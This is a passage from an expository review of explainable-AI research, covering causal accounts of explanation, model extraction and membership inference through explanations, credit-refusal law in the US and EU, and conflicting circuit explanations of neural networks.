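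*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) calculates how common explanation methods treat a more general case, in which each input has its own noise and the two noises are correlated. If the correlation is *c* and the noises have standard deviations *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, the best predictor gives *x*<sub>2</sub> a weight of −*c* × *s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub> for every unit of weight on *x*<sub>1</sub>. With a correlation of 0.8 and *s*<sub>1</sub> three times as large as *s*<sub>2</sub>, that weight is −2.4. Ranking the inputs by the size of their weights would then put *x*<sub>2</sub>, the uninformative input, first.

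LIME, SHAP and several other methods gave *x*<sub>2</sub> some importance whenever the noises were correlated. A common test of faithfulness, which removes an input and measures how much worse the model performs, did too. Four methods gave *x*<sub>2</sub> exactly zero importance, and all four use the statistics of the training data as well as the model.

Whether the other methods made a mistake depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, distinguishes influence on the model's decision from a statistical relation to the target. An engineer debugging the model wants to know about influence, so crediting *x*<sub>2</sub> is correct for her purpose. Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it is associated with the target. This definition keeps a doctor or scientist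 from reading meaning into *x*<sub>2</sub>, but they can use an association only to answer a question about seeing. Asthma is associated with survival, so it meets the definition, and a method that handled every suppressor correctly could still mislead a hospital about it.

A rejected applicant wants to change the decision, so he needs to know about causes in both the model and the world. In the earlier example, the lender told him that using 30 percent of his card limit would raise his estimate to 91 percent if nothing else changed. He might reach 30 percent by opening another card, which would raise his total limit. But a new card would also lower the average age of his accounts, which would lower the network's estimate. Because 91 percent is only one point above the cut-off, acting on the lender's statement this way could get him rejected again, even though the statement was true of the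 network.

### Does explanation need a true causal model?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, criticizes explanation methods for treating inputs as if people could change them one at a time. More broadly, Karimi argues that researchers keep disagreeing about explanation methods because they neglect the true causal model of the system, which would settle the disagreement.

Karimi lists six questions that people ask of explainable AI:

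- What explains the distribution of the data, and what factors generate it?
- How does the model turn inputs into outputs, and how do its internal mechanisms work?
- Why did the model make this decision, and why would it differ if the input had been different?

Karimi's argument depends on calling an answer to any of these questions "accurate and complete" only if it is identical to the answer that the true causal model would give. The sufficiency theorem is that someone with the whole true model can answer all six questions, provided that the model has no causal loops and no unmeasured common causes. The necessity theorem is that any model that differs from the true one, even in a single equation or in the probabilities of its hidden variables, gives a wrong answer to at least one of them.

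Both theorems follow almost directly from how Karimi sets up the problem. The true model is sufficient because a structural causal model is designed to answer questions about seeing, doing and imagining. The necessity theorem also assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. A rival model must therefore give at least one answer that differs from the true model's, and that answer is wrong by definition. The theorems give no independent reason to think that a good explanation has to match a causal model.

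Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and replies that the theorems describe an ideal. Statisticians also define the best possible classifier, although they can rarely build it, so that they know what real classifiers are approximating. This is a good reason to define the ideal, but it does not show that people need it in practice, because "necessary" here means necessary for answering all six questions perfectly. The lender can find out whether its network would approve the applicant at 30 percent card use by running the network once, without a causal model of household debt. Karimi accepts that explanations based on associations may be enough to detect patterns or biases, and that how much causal knowledge someone needs depends on their purpose.

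The true causal model may also not be enough for the person asking. The lender already has such a model of its own network. The 50,000 weights and the rule for combining them are equations that predict the result of any change to the inputs or inner units, but nobody can make sense of them. Karimi concedes that even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts people use. An answer can therefore be "accurate and complete" by Karimi's definition without making the network interpretable to anyone.

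The thesis is most useful for sorting questions. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world that produced the applications, and examining the network's weights will not answer it. "How does the network weigh its inputs?" is about the model, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about one decision. Much of the confusion in the asthma and suppressor examples comes from answering one kind of question when someone has asked another.

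### Trade-offs as conflicting demands for stability

The ICML paper *Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) uses causal models to explain why the demands people make of AI conflict with each other. It treats each demand as a requirement that a model's behavior stay stable when something changes.

| Demand | What changes | How the model should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A protected attribute, such as age | Stay the same |
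| Privacy | One person's record joins or leaves the training data | Stay nearly the same |
| Robustness | The model moves to another hospital or population | Perform equally well |
| Explainability | Relevant or irrelevant features of the case | Respond predictably to relevant changes and ignore the rest |

Accuracy on the training data often conflicts with this stability, because a model maximizes accuracy by using every association that helps prediction, including those that one of these changes would break. Binkyte and colleagues argue that trade-offs are unavoidable when different demands require stability under incompatible sets of changes. A causal graph, which shows which variables directly affect which others, can reduce the conflict. Engineers can use it to block one route by which age affects a prediction and keep another, instead of suppressing everything connected with age.

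They illustrate this with a model that has to predict which of 6,000 simulated patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. They count the effect of age on readmission through laboratory results as legitimate, but its direct effect and its effect through the type of insurance as unfair. Hospitals affect readmission through their policies, and they also leave artifacts in the measurements that can help predict readmission but don't affect it.

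The experimenters compared five methods:

- The ordinary model used every input except the hospital itself. Its accuracy was competitive, but it did worst on fairness, privacy and robustness.
- The privacy method added noise to all the inputs. This reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer a patient's type of insurance from correlated information.
- The fairness method penalized differences between the average predictions for the two age groups. It scored well on fairness but also weakened the legitimate route through laboratory results, so it lost accuracy and relied more on the artifacts.
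- The causal method used the graph to discard everything except the laboratory results and the hospital. It had the best scores for accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability.
- The partly causal method knew that insurance stood in for age and trained on data from six hospital environments. It did best on a hospital that was missing from its training data.

The simulation guaranteed some of these results. The explainability score is the share of variation in the predictions that comes from laboratory results and the hospital, so a model with no other inputs must score 100 percent. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a sound test of explainability would need human subjects. The fairness score measures how much a prediction changes with the type of insurance, which the causal model is not given. The causal model was also the only one that had the hospital as a direct input,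 which may explain part of its accuracy. Because all the results come from one set of equations, they show how a graph can separate routes that a blanket rule would suppress together, but not how often this would work with real patients.

The graph does not determine which routes are fair. In the simulation, people decided that the route through laboratory results was legitimate and the route through insurance was not. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some conflicts are disagreements about values, and that stronger privacy often makes a model less useful regardless of its causal structure.

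Their account covers fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability, but not reproducibility or disclosure. Reproducibility would fit easily, since someone who retrains a model wants its decisions to stay the same when the random starting weights change. Disclosure fits poorly because it is a demand on the model's owner, not on how the model behaves. Publishing the lender's rule about card balances changes how applicants behave without changing the rule.

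### One set of data, several causal stories

Someone who wants to use a causal graph first has to find the right one, and observation alone often cannot settle which it is. Suppose a lender has these invented records of 100 customers:

| | Missed payments | No missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| High card use | 12 | 28 |
| Low card use | 6 | 54 |

Two causal explanations fit the table exactly. High card use may cause missed payments by leaving people with bills they cannot pay. In that case, 30 percent of heavy users miss payments, compared with 10 percent of the others. Or missed payments may cause high card use, because fees and interest push up the balance. In that case, two-thirds of those who missed payments have high card use, compared with about one-third of those who did not.

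Now suppose the lender gets every customer to use less of their limit. If high card use causes missed payments, the share of customers who miss payments falls from 18 to 10 percent. If missed payments cause high card use, or losing a job causes both, the share stays at 18 percent. Records of a million more customers would not help distinguish between these explanations if they showed the same proportions. The effect of card use is not identifiable from this table, meaning that the data fit more than one answer.

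Data on additional variables can rule out some causal explanations. If *X* affects *Z* and *Z* affects *Y*, then *X* and *Y* are normally associated, but the association disappears among cases with the same value of *Z*. The same is true if *Z* is a common cause of *X* and *Y*. These two graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same pattern of associations, so observation cannot distinguish them. Karimi's proof lists a third graph alongside them, in which *X* and *Y* both affect *Z*. But data can usually distinguish this graph from the other two, because in it *X* and *Y* are unrelated until someone selects cases by their value of *Z*.

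The Causal Hierarchy Theorem makes the problem general. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states it, the causal models for which information from one level settles every question at a higher level have measure zero. Roughly, a causal model picked at random would almost certainly not be one of them. *Pearl Causal Hierarchy on Image Data* (2022) concludes that answering questions about doing requires causal knowledge from outside the observational data. Some of these questions can still be answered. For example, a lender that knew its customers' card use had risen before they missed any payments could discard the story about fees.

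Automatic methods for finding causal graphs also rely on outside assumptions, often that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. Karimi adds that the number of records these methods need can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The lender's 200 inputs form 19,900 pairs, and each pair might be linked in either direction or not at all.

In the commentary *Implications of causality in artificial intelligence*, Bélisle-Pipon (2025) points out that researchers lack a known truth against which to check a causal model. A causal model can also be wrong about people whom the data barely cover, such as marginalized groups. Calling a model causal therefore does not make it trustworthy. This objection applies to causal models built from real data. The simulation by Binkyte and colleagues avoided it by giving the causal method the true graph.

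Binkyte and colleagues also discuss methods that need no complete graph, such as training on data from many environments to make a model less likely to use associations that hold only in some of them. They warn that if every environment has the same hidden influence, the model may learn a stable but misleading association. The pneumonia case could be an example. If every hospital sends asthma patients to intensive care, asthma will be associated with survival in all of them until one hospital uses the model to send those patients home.

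It is much easier to establish causes inside a model, because an experimenter can intervene on it as often as she likes without harming a patient. She can change one input, hold the others fixed and run the model again. She still has to interpret the results carefully, because a network may contain several pathways that can each produce the same output, so disabling one may change nothing. If she only wants to know how the inputs affect a decision, she needs permission to submit altered inputs and see the results, but not access to the weights.

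## Can a model be understandable while its workings stay secret?

Anyone who can submit altered inputs to a model and see the results can also copy it. A rival could send the lender invented applications, record the decisions, and train its own model to reproduce them. Security researchers call this model extraction. It works even if the lender explains nothing, but explanations can make it much faster. A lender with a readable model therefore has a commercial reason to say little about it, even though refused applicants want to know as much as possible.

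### How explanations help someone copy a model

Suppose the rival wants to find the cut-off in the lender's second rule, which refuses anyone who owes more than half of their total card limit. If the lender reveals only its decisions, the rival can submit applications that are perfect except for the amount owed, each time halving the range that could contain the cut-off. About seven applications would locate it to within one percentage point. If the refusal letter quotes the rule, one application is enough, because the rule gives the outcome for every applicant above 50 percent, whatever else is in their file, rather than for a single case.

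Other explanations, such as gradients, reveal more. A gradient lists how fast a model's output changes with each input, so a lender that used a linear model and gave applicants the gradient of their score would be publishing the model's weights. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, describes an experiment by Milli and colleagues on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. A copy trained on the network's gradients reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 queries, while one trained only on its answers needed 1,000.

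Few lenders would send anyone a gradient, but they might well send a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar application that would have succeeded. An example is the lender's statement that it would approve the applicant at 30 percent card use. The applicant learns of a change that would reverse the decision, but a rival could also learn roughly where approvals begin. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained copies of models on such explanations. According to Oksuz and colleagues, one copy of a model that used census records to predict whether people had high incomes agreed with the original on about 93 percent of cases after 1,000 queries.

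That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about three-quarters of the people in those records are in the lower income group, so a copy that always predicted lower income would agree with the model most of the time. A comparison with an older method is better evidence. The attackers could beat that method without knowing how the data were distributed, even when it had eight times as many answers and full knowledge of the distribution. Copying also worked better when the model offered several different counterfactuals at once, which is also what an applicant looking for the easiest change would want.

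Explanations do not always help someone copy a model. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, LIME and SHAP made simple models of tabular records easier to copy but helped little with image models, where they scored individual pixels. Withholding explanations does not keep them from attackers, who can generate their own by running a method like LIME on the model's answers.

### What explanations reveal about people

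In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained its model only on patients with one disease, the answer could reveal a diagnosis. Counterfactuals, which show how an input would have to change to reverse a decision, can help the attacker. A model often responds differently to records it was trained on than to new ones, so the size of the change needed may differ too.

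Pawelczyk and colleagues, as reported by Oksuz and colleagues, tested this on home-equity credit records. Given one person from the training data and one from outside it, the attack rated the member as more likely to be in the data 67.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When it wrongly flagged only 1 percent of outsiders, it identified 5.13 percent of members. At those rates, it would flag about 51 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 outsiders. With 100,000 outsiders, it would flag about 1,000 of them and the same 51 members. In several tests on other data, the attack did little better than chance.

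An explanation can also reveal private information about the person who receives it. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose each percentage point of card use lowers the score by 0.4, and the average customer uses 30 percent of their limit. If an applicant is told in a letter that card use lowered his score by 12 points, he must be 30 percentage points above average, at 60 percent. Someone who knew the weights could work this out if the applicant posted the letter online for advice, even with his financial details removed. Toma and Kikuchi showed that such reconstruction is exact for linear regression when the SHAP values are exact. It is less reliable for other models.

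### Gaming a known rule

Revealing a rule also makes it easier to game, as Lipton warned about credit scores. In 2011 the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover documented this in Colombia, where the government scored households from 0 to 100 to decide who was poor enough for welfare programs. After local officials received the scoring formula in 1997, an unusual number of households began scoring just below the eligibility threshold of 47.

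A real change in poverty would not produce a sudden break at exactly that score, so the break is good evidence of manipulation. It was larger where elections for mayor were more competitive, which suggests that local politicians were involved, not just households adjusting their own answers. Officials had received the formula, but the public had not. A lender that shares its rules with its loan officers but keeps them secret from applicants could have the same problem.

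### A faithful explanation that gives little away

Copying is a more serious concern for the readable models Rudin advocates, because an explanation taken directly from such a model contains its actual reasoning. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, worry that lenders will keep using black boxes with unfaithful explanations if readable models are too easy to copy. With their method, Faithful Defense, they aim to give every refused applicant a completely faithful explanation while ensuring that an attacker who collects these explanations learns little more than from the refusals alone.

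It works on decision sets, which are lists of rules, each made of conditions joined by "and". The model rejects anyone who meets every condition of at least one rule. The lender's three rules form a decision set with one condition per rule. Engineers can also convert decision trees and many of the scoring tables used in finance into this form.

Zhong and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant met. If *r* is the set of conditions in that rule and *e* is the set in the explanation, the requirement is

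*r* ⊆ *e*

The explanation may include extra conditions, as long as they are also true of the applicant. It needs to cover only one of the rules he met, and the letter would include a warning that there may be other reasons.

Their example is a model that refuses applicants with an "income below 5,000". The lender writes to a 20-year-old applicant that it refused him because he has an "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". This explanation is faithful by the definition, because the model does refuse everyone who fits that description. A rival who reads the letter learns that the model refuses young people with low incomes, but not that it also refuses older people with low incomes.

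The lender chooses extra conditions, up to a fixed number, that leave the explanation covering as few people in its training data as possible. Suppose 12 earlier applicants had incomes below 5,000. Five of them own a home, another five have savings, and two have neither. Six of the 12 are over 20, three of them homeowners and three savers. The new applicant is 20, rents, and has no savings.

If the lender can add only one condition, "age 20 or under" is the best choice, because it excludes six people while "rents" or "no savings" would exclude five. If it can add two, it has a choice of methods:

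- The **greedy method** picks the best single condition and then the best one to add to it. It starts with age, which excludes six people. Adding "rents" excludes the two remaining homeowners, so the explanation still covers four people.
- The **exact method** uses integer programming, a standard technique for searching combinations, to find the best pair. "Rents" and "no savings" together exclude ten people, which leaves two.

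The greedy method always excludes at least 63 percent as many people as the best choice would. In the experiments, it usually took less than a tenth of a second, while the exact method usually took seconds. The lender also records past explanations and reuses one whenever it fits a new applicant, to avoid revealing anything new.

### Three attackers and six kinds of explanation

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of credit records, the largest being 10,459 records from FICO. The readable models they wanted to protect were about as accurate as black boxes. On the FICO records, the readable model was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.0 percent for the best black box.

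Each attacker could submit 2,000 applications and knew how common each value of each input was, but not which values tended to occur together. One attacker submitted random applications that no earlier explanation covered. Another used active learning, a technique for choosing the most informative application to submit next. The third took an application that the model had refused and moved one value just past the boundary in the explanation, for example by raising an income below 5,000 to 5,001. This attacker was usually the most effective at uncovering the model's refusals.

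The experimenters compared six kinds of explanation, along with giving none at all.

| Method | What the refused applicant gets |
|---|---|
| Base rule | The rule itself |
| Random | The rule and randomly chosen true conditions |
| Greedy | The rule and the conditions that the greedy method chooses |
| Exact | The rule and the best possible conditions |
| Exact with filler | The same, plus random conditions up to the length limit |
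| LIME | An approximate rule based on the model's behavior near the applicant |

All three versions of Faithful Defense revealed the refusals of fewer people than the base rule or random additions did, on every set of records and against every attacker. On the two larger sets, copies trained on their explanations usually made more mistakes than copies trained on the other explanations, and sometimes about as many as copies made without any explanations. This advantage was less clear on the smallest set, which had only 480 records.

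LIME was sometimes slightly better at protecting the model, but only because its explanations were often wrong. They wrongly predicted refusal for 19.8 percent of the FICO applicants whom the model would approve. The rate for the other five methods was zero, as it had to be, because their explanations include every condition of a refusal rule along with some others, so anyone who fits the explanation also meets the rule. Such explanations pass this test of faithfulness even if the extra conditions are chosen at random.

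### What the extra condition costs the applicant

The 20-year-old can use his letter to check whether the lender has his income right, and he can appeal if he thinks the rule is unreasonable. But he could easily conclude from the letter that he should apply again after his birthday, when the lender would still refuse him under the same rule. The definition requires the conditions together to guarantee a refusal, but it doesn't require each one to have made a difference.

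Zhong and colleagues defend the longer explanation by pointing out that the lender could split its rule in two. Both rules would refuse people with incomes below 5,000, but one would apply to those aged 20 or under and the other to those over 20. The resulting model would make exactly the same decisions as the original, and "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under" would be one of its rules.

The two models are equivalent, but the same argument would justify adding any condition. The lender could split the rule between people born on a Tuesday and everyone else, then tell an applicant that he was refused for having a low income and being born on a Tuesday. In both versions of the model, changing his age or birthday but not his income would not change the decision. Splitting the rule changes how the lender writes the model but does not make age a cause of the refusal.

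In Zhong and colleagues' example, the method keeps the model secret by weakening the causal information in its explanations, although they do not draw this conclusion themselves. The added condition hides from a rival how many people the rule covers, and for the same reason it hides from the applicant which condition matters. The applicant may be worse off than the rival, because he has only his own file, while the rival can submit the same application with the age changed to 21, see another refusal and start to suspect that age is irrelevant.

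In an appendix, they accept that their method does not aim to provide recourse, meaning advice on how to get a different decision. They argue that many people cannot change their job or credit history, that a lender cannot know what such a change would require of them, and that the law requires explanations but not recourse. They also acknowledge that telling someone which change would reverse the decision reveals which inputs the model uses. Yet the main paper lists improving one's situation among the benefits of their explanations, a benefit that the applicant who waits for his birthday does not get.

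The lender has other ways to explain the same refusal, and the differences matter in law.

| Explanation | What the applicant learns | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Income" | Income counted against him, but not by how much it would have to rise. | The model uses income. |
| "Income below 5,000 and age 20 or under" | This combination guarantees a refusal. | The model refuses young people with low incomes. |
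| "Income below 5,000" | He has to earn more, although another rule might still stop him. | The whole rule |
| "We would have approved you with an income of 5,000." | This change would have reversed the decision. | An approved case right at the cut-off |

### Reasons for refusal in American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, govern the letters lenders send when they refuse credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on the regulation, a lender must give its principal reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". But the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

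Zhong and colleagues therefore overstate the law when they write that an explanation must reveal the model's actual reasoning process. By the commentary's standard, the reason "income" would probably be enough, and the lender could keep its cut-off and formula secret without any special method. The reason that includes age is more doubtful, because the CFPB requires reasons for credit scoring systems to relate only to the factors in the system, and the original rule does not use age. A lender that had really split its rule in two could claim to have considered age, but a regulator could reply that age never affected a decision. The Act also restricts how lenders may use age, so mentioning it could attract unwanted attention.

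Some guidance that lawyers and researchers still cite is no longer in force. A 2022 circular covered credit refusals based on complex algorithms. Zhong and colleagues quote the CFPB's director as saying that year that such algorithms do not diminish an applicant's right to a specific explanation. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders using AI that they could not rely on its checklist of sample reasons unless those were the real reasons.

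The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), it cited reducing compliance burdens as one reason and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". Both circulars were still listed in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* in June 2026.

The duty did not come from the circulars and remains in force. In an August 2026 copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, Regulation B's Appendix C still does not allow a lender to check the closest reason on a form if that was not the factor it used. The CFPB changed Regulation B in July 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists changes to discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs, not to refusal letters. The larger change may be in enforcement, because the agency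 said in the same 2025 notice that it was reducing its own enforcement to what statutes require. State attorneys general and other federal regulators also have powers in this area.

### Trade secrets in European law

The leading European case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It also told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and it relied on trade secrecy to avoid telling her more.

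The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought this information should include the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to each of the woman's details, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check her own.

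The Court of Justice interpreted the right differently, holding that the woman was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a form that would let her understand which of her data the company had used. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. But the judges said that a national court could find it enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

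This is a counterfactual explanation, so the judges approved the kind of information that Faithful Defense is designed to withhold. They did not make it compulsory, so Zhong and colleagues can still say that the law does not require recourse. But an explanation with an irrelevant age condition would be hard to reconcile with the ruling, because it would mislead an applicant about which data affected the decision.

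The judges also ruled that if a company claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, confirms that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

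Under this arrangement, a judge can check an explanation against the model without the company having to publish the model. Customers could still pool their explanations, but a lender can limit each person to questions about their own file, making it hard to collect the thousand answers used in the census experiment. This limit protects a complicated model better than a simple one, so the models that are easiest to explain to applicants can also be the hardest to keep secret. Oksuz and colleagues describe work by Otto and colleagues showing that an attacker who can choose the questions and receives exact counterfactuals in return needs only a few to recover every weight in a linear classifier.

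## Why can one repeatable result have many conflicting explanations?

Someone who has only ordinary customers' records may find that several models fit all those records equally well, but that each gives a different reason for the same decision. An attacker can avoid this ambiguity with a simple model because he chooses his own queries, and a few are enough to recover the model's weights.

### Two inputs that always agree

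Suppose the lender records whether a customer pays by direct debit and whether she uses its app. In the old records these two inputs always match, because setting up a direct debit was part of installing the app. Of the customers with both, 92 percent repaid, compared with 80 percent of those with neither. Three simple models fit these records, each starting from 80 percent and adding percentage points.

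| Model | Points for direct debit | Points for app | Both | Neither | Direct debit without app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-debit model | 12 | 0 | 92% | 80% | 92% |
| App model | 0 | 12 | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| Average model | 6 | 6 | 92% | 80% | 86% |

All three models give every past customer the same estimate, so the lender could test them on a million old records without finding a difference. But each model would provide a different explanation for a customer's score of 92 percent. Their estimates differ only when someone changes one input and not the other. For example, if the lender starts accepting direct debits by post, the direct-debit model will approve an applicant who has a direct debit but no app, and the other two will reject him.

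The random starting weights can decide which model the lender ends up with. At each step, training changes each weight in proportion to the error and the value of its input. The two inputs always have the same value, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. If the direct-debit weight starts at 10 and the app weight at −2, training adds 2 to each and produces the direct-debit model. If they start at −2 and 10, it produces the app model, and if both start at 4, it produces the average. An engineer who fixes the seed will get the same explanation on every run, even though a different seed could have produced a different explanation.

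She can find out which model she has by running it once on an application with a direct debit and no app. She still won't know whether direct debits or the app have anything to do with repayment, and she can't learn that from the old records.

Different models can fit the same data almost equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five predictors from 30 variables. Breiman observed that many of the resulting models usually fit almost as well as the best one, and each identifies a different set of variables as important.

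In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed that modern networks have the same problem, which they called *underspecification*. The training data and the usual tests do not determine which model training will produce. They retrained image classifiers from different random seeds. The classifiers were about equally accurate on ordinary test images but differed much more on distorted ones. Networks that detected diabetic eye disease equally well in the usual test performed differently on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

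### Two pathways that are each enough

Sometimes explanations conflict because a network's output has more causes than it needs, which is called *overdetermination*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on why explanations of networks go wrong, gives the example of a tiny network that takes an input of 0 or 1. Two inner units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

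Researchers often test which parts of a network matter by switching some off (ablation) and checking whether the output changes. The table shows the results here for an input of 1.

| Test | Output | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off A | 1 | A does not matter. |
| Switch off B | 1 | B does not matter. |
| Keep A and switch off B | 1 | A is the whole explanation. |
| Keep B and switch off A | 1 | B is the whole explanation. |
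| Switch off both | 0 | At least one of them matters. |

Switching off A and keeping only B are the same experiment, yet they seem to support different conclusions. Experimenters will find that A is unnecessary if they test for necessity, but sufficient if they test for sufficiency. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable.

A different intervention distinguishes between the explanations. If the experimenter forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1. This rules out the explanation that mentions only B, which predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 in the same way rules out the explanation that mentions only A, so only the explanation with both units remains. In a large network, though, a backup pathway may become active only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal it.

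Large models do have such backups. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues disabled one layer of a language model and found that later layers often compensated. They called this the hydra effect.

The AI company Goodfire published a demonstration in which a large language model answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. After Goodfire removed 18 selected neurons (single units of the model), it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked whether such a group is the only one that can change an answer. The experiments used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as those that require identifying a film's hero and then the hero's villain.

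For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with the values they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz repeated the test with all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer on their own. This was more common when the model had been less confident in its answer, but Yavuz noticed that pattern only after looking at the data. Yavuz mostly judged these subsets by the scores of the two competing answers, not by the text the model then wrote.

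Yavuz also found that two standard causal tests can give conflicting results for the same neurons. In questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a small model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values barely changed from one question to the next. A researcher who had run only the first test might have concluded that these neurons store facts such as the capital of France. Together, the tests show that the answer depended on these neurons even though they did not encode which city was correct.

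### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how many explanations can fit one network by training networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two inner layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

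- **Starting with the network:** they looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behavior without the rest. They found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logical operations, such as "A and B", that matched the units' actual values. The average circuit had about 536 such readings, or 45,543 in all.
- **Starting with an algorithm:** they took two procedures for computing XOR and looked for units that responded to interventions as each procedure predicted. Both procedures matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

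When the inner layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first approach. Training a network on up to four logical operations at once reduced the count, possibly because it left less of the network unused.

The explanations conflict less than these counts suggest, because some differ only in their labels. In one network that Méloux and colleagues describe, two of the competing algorithms use the same units and differ only in whether a unit stands for "A or B" or for its opposite. But the same network has two units that can each be interpreted as "A or B", so some of the explanations do differ about where the computation happens.

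Nobody can search a large network this way, but Méloux and colleagues searched the last few layers of one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

### Do different circuits do different things?

Two circuits could have different connections and still perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this in a task where a language model continues a sequence it has already seen. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common words in some tests and rare words in others. The circuits for common and rare words looked different but worked about equally well on either kind. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.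 The same tests could detect a real difference, since they found one in small models that had learned two separate rules.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the method of analysis and reached a less comforting result. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation of a high-risk system's general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would write the same account. Mahale tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as it completed sentences such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to". Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings, including different ways of switching off components and of scoring the result. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement such as "early layers, distributed".

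About half of the combinations produced no circuit. Among the rest, two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement (41 percent) credited early layers, and the next (28 percent) credited late ones. Much of the disagreement was about the circuit's size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by whether the statement named early, middle or late layers, they disagreed 27 percent of the time. That is lower than the 38 percent for random circuits, but still high for evidence in a legal filing.

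Mahale's circuits also behaved differently from one another, so they were not just different descriptions of one mechanism. This does not contradict Makou and colleagues, who kept one search method and changed the words. Together, the results suggest that an analyst who repeats her own method may get interchangeable circuits, while a colleague who uses other reasonable settings may get one that works differently. Mahale studied one model and one task, so nobody knows how often this happens elsewhere.

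Different models can also perform the same task in different ways. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports this for several language models of about a billion weights. Explanations that differ between such models may not conflict, because each may be correct for its own model.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this experiment and describes a similar one on a language model.

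The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018, but with random weights, so it had learned nothing. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and compared its internal activity with whether each review was positive. Several patterns of activity correlated with the reviews' sentiment, and a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activity, predicted it better than chance.

The correlations are false positives, like those in the salmon study, and a stricter threshold would remove them. The probe's success, by contrast, has a systematic cause. A random network scrambles words but does not erase them, so a probe can still learn to recognize "awful" after scrambling. The probe detects real information, but that information was already in the words, so its success does not show that the network had worked out what the reviewer thought.

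The paper sorts such failures into four kinds.

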